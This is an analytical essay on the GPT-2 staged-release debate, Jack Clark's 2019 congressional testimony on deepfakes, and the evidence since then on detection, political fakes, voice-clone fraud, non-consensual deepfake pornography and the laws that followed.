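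That last point also weakens his case for defence, since Grover might do worse against a larger model that its owner kept private. Defenders also did not always need a generator's weights (its trained parameters). In May, OpenAI had published roughly 250,000 samples from each model and setting, enough to train detectors on GPT-2's ordinary output. Defenders did need the weights to study attackers who trained the model further, which made its text harder to detect. The University of Texas was studying this for OpenAI, but it was one of only four named partners.

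The two sides agreed more than their argument suggested. Zellers had published the smaller Grover models but vetted applicants for the largest, which he had shared with more than 30 research teams. He admitted that his group had made these rules "in a completely unilateral way" and wanted the wider community to set them, perhaps by letting peer reviewers vote on whether to release a model. His team released the largest model to everyone after others had published large models of their own.

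### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI had conceded much of this in its February announcement. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" to withhold the model. It argued that the delay would limit how many groups could reproduce the model at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also expected that researchers would eventually need norms for publishing risky work, and it preferred to start testing them early.

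In August, Clark told MIT Technology Review that the AI community would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. If there were none, he said, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, in The Gradient, went further and argued that considering misuse before release was the only sustainable path for AI research.

This is a fairly persuasive defence of the norm. Grover's developers and the company Hugging Face adopted similar approaches, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought staged release had achieved little for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to copy, but had set a useful precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI called it "a useful experiment", though he had co-written the Malicious Use report and OpenAI was a member of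 the Partnership.

Withholding GPT-2 had a weakness as an experiment because OpenAI never stated what result would count as failure. If nobody misused the model, supporters could credit the precautions, while critics could conclude that the danger had been small.

### Clark's testimony to Congress

Clark took these ideas to the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June 2019, before the experiment was over. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), he said that the problem of synthetic media would get worse and that few technical remedies worked in isolation. He also said people would have to treat digital media as untrustworthy by default, unless it came with some sign of authenticity from a source they trusted.

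While preparing, Clark and his colleagues had searched for deepfake tools online. They found programs that could train deepfake systems in a web browser, using Google's Colab service, and a larger number of free tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also found companies selling fakes, but did not look at these closely because so much was free. This was good evidence that anyone could get the tools, but Clark did not report how convincing the results were or how much skill they required.

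As in 2018, Clark expected the technology itself to be hard to control, so he looked for controls in the systems around it. For instance, making it harder for criminals to fake their phone numbers could help defend against telephone fraud with cloned voices. He then proposed technical, institutional and political measures.

Clark's technical proposals concerned detection. In theory, a perfect GAN generator reduces even the best discriminator to guessing, and he wanted research into whether detectors could keep an advantage in the long run. He also suggested combining detectors with other evidence, such as signs that an uploader's account was a bot, because a forger would find it harder to fool both. He asked for steady funding through bodies such as the National Science Foundation because no single method would last.

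The institutional measures Clark had in mind were mostly actions by large platforms. They could verify that a video came unaltered from a phone's sensors, and label material of unclear origin "information provenance unknown". Editing software could log changes to images and video to give viewers a record of provenance. Platforms and news organisations could also share large generators and discriminators privately to learn what forgers might do. Clark noted that telling the public which items a detector had identified as fake might help forgers evade it.

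Clark mainly wanted government to measure how good AI systems were at making fakes and how well other systems could recognise them. "We don't know!" he wrote. He asked officials to bring researchers and companies together to agree on shared measurements, and to recruit their own experts to track AI progress. Without this, policy would keep falling behind the technology. He also asked for public education about AI and continued support for detection programmes. He suspected that large-scale regulation would become necessary as the technology developed, a change from his earlier view that it was "(mostly) a non-starter".

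Clark had also asked the AI community for comments and received 25 responses from people in industry, academia and other professions, including journalism. Common themes were that fakes were as much a media problem as a technological one, that regulating basic AI research would be unproductive, and that society should invest in provenance systems and watermarks for generated media. He gave no count for any of these views. The opposition to regulating research is unsurprising because his appeal was aimed at people in the field, and 25 responses from such a group are weak evidence of wider opinion. His written testimony did not mention fake pornography.

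### What Congress and others did next

Congress passed two sets of relevant measures over the next 18 months. The defence authorisation act for 2020, which became law in December 2019, required the Director of National Intelligence to report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes and to notify Congress of foreign deepfake campaigns aimed at US elections. It also authorised a competition for detection technology, with up to $5 million in prizes.

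A year later, the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act directed the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated media. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support work on measurements and standards for examining the output of GANs and similar systems. This was close to Clark's main request, but other people had asked for similar things and members of Congress had introduced deepfake bills before he testified, so the resemblance does not show that he influenced the act. Neither act required anyone to label fakes. In 2024, NIST began a programme that tests generators and detectors against each other.

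*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended outside audits during staged release, with a neutral "staged release board" choosing who got early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over unflattering results than if the company chose them itself. A staged release also has to be secure. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

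By 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were selling access to their strongest models as hosted services and keeping the weights private. This is closer to the controlled access that the Malicious Use report suggested studying than to the release of GPT-2, whose full model anyone could eventually download.

Clark's proposal for a log of edits closely resembles the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. The standard attaches to a file a signed record of its origin and changes. Some cameras, editing programs and AI generators support it, but websites often remove the record when someone uploads the file, and a missing record doesn't mean a picture is fake.

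Governments have also started to require labels. China's rules on visible and hidden labels for AI-generated material took effect in September 2025. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies to mark synthetic media and disclose deepfakes from August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market. California set the same start date for a law requiring large AI providers to embed provenance information in the images, video and audio their systems generate. It also passed rules requiring large platforms to show users this information from 2027. Clark had suggested something similar to Congress in 2019.

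## How serious the threat was: rival views and the evidence

Clark never estimated how much harm synthetic media would do, and he rarely said who would bear most of it. Others who testified to the House Intelligence Committee in June 2019 had firmer views but disagreed with one another.

### Three accounts of the danger

Westling (2019), in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes*, thought the danger was familiar. Jeffrey Westling was a fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that promotes free markets and limited government. His main precedent was Photoshop. In 1990, the year Adobe first sold it, *Newsweek* published "When Photographs Lie", which suggested that governments with something to hide would no longer have to fear photographers. In Westling's account, society then adapted without major legislation. People made fun of clumsy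 edits, scandals over retouched magazine covers taught readers to be wary, and news organisations promised not to alter their pictures. The *Los Angeles Times* fired a photographer who had merged two images from the Iraq war.

Westling expected the same to happen with video. He accepted that deepfakes would do harm in the meantime, so he wanted Congress to shorten the adjustment period by educating the public.

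He also doubted that a more realistic fake would do more damage. He argued that people tend to trust a post because they trust whoever shared it or because it fits what they already believe. He cited an experiment in which almost 30 per cent of the subjects came to remember, at least partly, an event that the researchers had made up. The experiment had only 24 subjects. The researchers also told them that a relative had supplied the story, so the result is better evidence that people believe a trusted source than that realism matters little.

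In VICE in 2018, Samantha Cole complained that the media had focused on possible political hoaxes instead of the women whom fake pornography had already harmed.

In *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2019), Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, described what happened to Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist. In 2018, anonymous users circulated a fake sex video of Ayyub, along with her home address, her phone number and the words "I am available". She received death and rape threats and could not write for weeks. Noelle Martin, an Australian, found her face in doctored pornographic pictures and later in a fake video. The police told her they could do nothing. Citron expected women and marginalised groups to suffer most from such videos. Victims can lose jobs when the videos appear in searches for their names.

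These cases are a problem for Westling's argument, and his statement did not mention fake pornography. The adaptation he described protects audiences from being fooled, but someone who knows that a sex video is fake can still share it, enjoy it or use it to threaten the woman it depicts.

Citron saw a different danger in politics, where people could dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. She and Robert Chesney, another law professor, had coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage this gives them. She told the House Intelligence Committee that this was what "most worries us", according to the hearing transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). Her example was President Trump, who had questioned the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he boasted about grabbing women. She thought people might have believed him if they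 had known more about deepfakes.

Public education, Westling's main remedy, therefore also helps liars. Citron still supported it but wanted it to warn people about the liar's dividend.

### The Gabon video

In a footnote to his written testimony, Clark cited "compelling evidence" that people who knew about deepfakes had become more suspicious of government video. His evidence was a 2019 Mother Jones article about Gabon, *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video*.

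Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been abroad for medical treatment since October 2018, and some people thought he was dead. In December the vice-president announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke. The government then released a video of his New Year's address, in which his face looked stiff and he blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the usual rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against him, called it a deepfake. A week after the release, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video's oddness as a sign that something was wrong with the president.

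Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, also thought something looked wrong but could not say whether the video was fake. Later forensic analysis found no sign of alteration, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* (2019). MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery.

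The Gabon case shows that an accusation of fakery can spread when experts cannot quickly settle it, but it is weaker evidence than Clark suggested. A genuine video of a visibly ill president would have given the soldiers much the same excuse, and the government had already lost people's trust by hiding his condition. The case is also not a clear example of the liar's dividend, because nobody used the idea of deepfakes to escape blame for something on a recording.

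Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno later tested the liar's dividend in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. This suggests that video had lost less credibility than Citron feared, at least when they ran the experiments. Politicians have tried the tactic anyway. In August 2024, Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated.

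### Telling fakes from real media

Westling expected many fakes to contain mistakes that anyone could see. Clark had reported a test of this in *Import AI 132* in February 2019. The test used FaceForensics++, a collection of videos for training detectors, built from 1,000 YouTube clips that were each altered with three programs, two for swapping faces and one for reenactment. The 143 people who tried to tell real from fake were right 71 per cent of the time on high-quality video and 61 per cent on low-quality video.

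Poor quality is normal online because websites compress what users upload. Compression also destroys traces that forensic software relies on, as David Doermann told the House Intelligence Committee. Doermann had run a media forensics programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Clark began his item by predicting that "we're soon going to lose all trust in digital images and video". He ended it more cautiously, saying it was an open question whether fake imagery would be "defense dominant" or "offense dominant", meaning whether people spotting fakes or people making them would have the advantage. His more cautious view fits the results better, since most participants still did somewhat better than chance.

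People could not tell real faces from still images made by StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, in an experiment by Farid and Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University. They showed 315 people 128 faces each, half of them synthetic. *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* gives the average score as 48.2 per cent, slightly below chance. Another 219 people learned what flaws to look for and received feedback after every answer, but averaged only 59.0 per cent. This supports Clark's view in 2018 that StyleGAN's faces could fool most people, although the experiment used a later version of the system.

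Recent results vary with the generator. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) extended the problem from invented people to faces that viewers already know. But in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 young adults scored 65.48 per cent on faces made with Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. They saw each face for only 2.75 seconds. Participants who reported paying attention to the smoothness of the skin tended to do better.

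The same people scored only 53.95 per cent on voices, half of which were clones made with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs. Participants' confidence did not predict well whether they had judged a voice correctly, and those who were good at spotting fake faces were not reliably good at spotting fake voices. Everyone in the study knew that some of the material was synthetic, so people who are not expecting a fake would probably do worse.

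Detection software has had trouble with fakes it was not trained on. In 2020 Facebook announced the results of its Deepfake Detection Challenge, which had more than 2,000 entrants. The best score was 82.56 per cent on the public test videos but only 65.18 per cent on a hidden set. A year earlier Doermann had explained why, saying that detectors worked on the output of particular programs, partly because forgers had concentrated on fooling the eye and had not yet tried to cover their traces.

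The evidence on detection favours Citron over Westling. People can no longer reliably identify fake still faces and cloned voices by looking or listening for obvious mistakes, and someone who wants to deny a genuine recording can cite this difficulty. But the participants in these tests did not know who had shared the faces and voices or why, and Westling had argued that this context matters more than realism.

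### Realism and distribution

The most widely discussed political fake of 2019 did not use AI. In May someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, so that she seemed drunk. The video received millions of views on Facebook within 48 hours. Journalists and researchers called it a cheapfake, meaning misleading media made with ordinary editing. The disinformation researcher Britt Paris told MIT Technology Review that a deepfake detector would not have caught it, because only the speed had changed.

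YouTube deleted the clip, while Facebook labelled it false and slowed its spread. Citron thought platforms should have taken it down. Jim Himes, a Democratic member of the committee, called her position one of the "more scary things" he had heard that morning, because a similar rule might apply to satire. Clint Watts, a researcher on influence operations, proposed that platforms send any video to human reviewers once it began to spread unusually fast. His proposal would also cover cheapfakes, since it does not depend on the technique used to make the video.

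Westling thought the episode had done some good, because news reports about the clip taught millions of people that video can mislead. He gave no evidence that the people who believed the clip saw those reports. His more general point holds up well, though. Simple editing was enough to reach a huge audience ready to believe the worst of a politician.

At the hearing, Watts mentioned a less dramatic use of generated faces. He cited an Associated Press story, published hours earlier, about a LinkedIn account that used a synthetic portrait and seemed to be part of an espionage operation. Clark was on the same panel, so it is harder to explain why he didn't mention deception in his item on free portraits three months later.

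Larger cases followed. In December 2019, Facebook removed a network of hundreds of accounts that promoted pro-Trump material through a media outlet called The BL. Many of the accounts had GAN-made profile pictures. In 2020, people linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency used such pictures for the invented editors of Peace Data, a false news site that hired real freelance journalists.

A generated portrait is useful to these operations because a reverse image search cannot trace it to a real person, as it might a stolen photograph. It may also help an account win trust, since participants in another of Nightingale and Farid's experiments rated synthetic faces 7.7 per cent more trustworthy than real ones, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*. But the pictures did not bring these operations an audience. The BL network had bought advertising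 and built up large groups and pages, while Peace Data attracted few followers. StyleGAN also places the eyes in the same position in every portrait, which helps investigators find accounts that use its images.

By 2024, anyone who wanted to disrupt an election had far better tools. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reviewed 78 political deepfakes that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from that year's elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made content similar to the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

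Their sample contained only fakes that someone had noticed and reported, so it could not include deceptions that nobody discovered. It also provides little evidence about messages sent in private. Even so, the evidence on political fakes mostly favours Westling. Clark's forecasts focused on how easily people could make convincing media, but most of these campaigns were limited by their ability to reach people and win their trust.

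### Who was harmed

The best early count of deepfakes supports Cole. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report by the Amsterdam company Deeptrace, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. Joseph Cox reported that 96 per cent of them were non-consensual pornography, which leaves fewer than 600 others. According to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, the total had doubled between December 2018 and July 2019, and every pornographic video the researchers found was of a woman. The researchers knew of no disinformation campaign that had used a deepfake.

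Deeptrace sold detection services, so it had a commercial interest in making deepfakes look like a growing problem. That interest does not explain why it found so little political use of deepfakes, since finding more would have made its services easier to sell to governments. Its count of deepfakes also left out anything people shared privately.

The abuse has since grown far beyond what a count of videos can measure. Newer tools need only one photograph and an instruction. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample and did not establish how many images showed real people without their consent, so the number of victims is unknown.

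Fraud was the other early harm. In 2019, criminals phoned the head of a British energy company, imitated the voice of his German superior and persuaded him to transfer about $243,000. Fortune (2019) reported that the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, publicised the case to raise awareness. Outsiders had only the insurer's word that software had produced the voice. In 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call in which the firm's finance chief and the other colleagues were all fakes.

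Neither case shows how common such fraud is, but both fit Clark's early worry about voices better than his worry about propaganda. They also qualify Westling's argument, because a caller who sounds like the boss gains the trust that Westling thought people gave to familiar sources. Realism therefore matters a great deal in this kind of fraud.

Clark returned to voice cloning in 2024, when he covered Microsoft's VALL-E 2 in *Import AI 377*. He argued that showing something is possible sometimes spreads a technology more than the original research does, so he expected someone to use almost instant cloning soon, even though Microsoft was keeping its system private. He saw many benefits but thought it would add to what he called "reality collapse". Criminals and political operatives were already using slower versions. That January, thousands of New Hampshire voters had received calls in which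 a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on automated calls covered AI-generated voices.

The law on intimate images still had gaps. In 2019, Citron told the House Intelligence Committee that someone who had posted the video of Ayyub in the United States would probably not have faced criminal charges. Cyberstalking laws required repeated acts by the same person, but in an online mob one person might post a picture and another an address. Suing was expensive, and websites were generally immune from liability for what their users posted.

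Virginia extended its ban on non-consensual pornography to faked images weeks after the hearing. In May 2025, the federal Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain criminalized sharing faked intimate images in 2024 and creating them in 2026.

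On intimate images, the evidence clearly favours Cole and Citron, and Westling's hope that society could adapt without major legislation was not fulfilled. His warning about overbroad rules still has some force. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse and whose vice-president in 2019 was Citron, supported a criminal ban but objected to the Take It Down Act's removal rule. It feared that people would use false complaints to get lawful material taken down.
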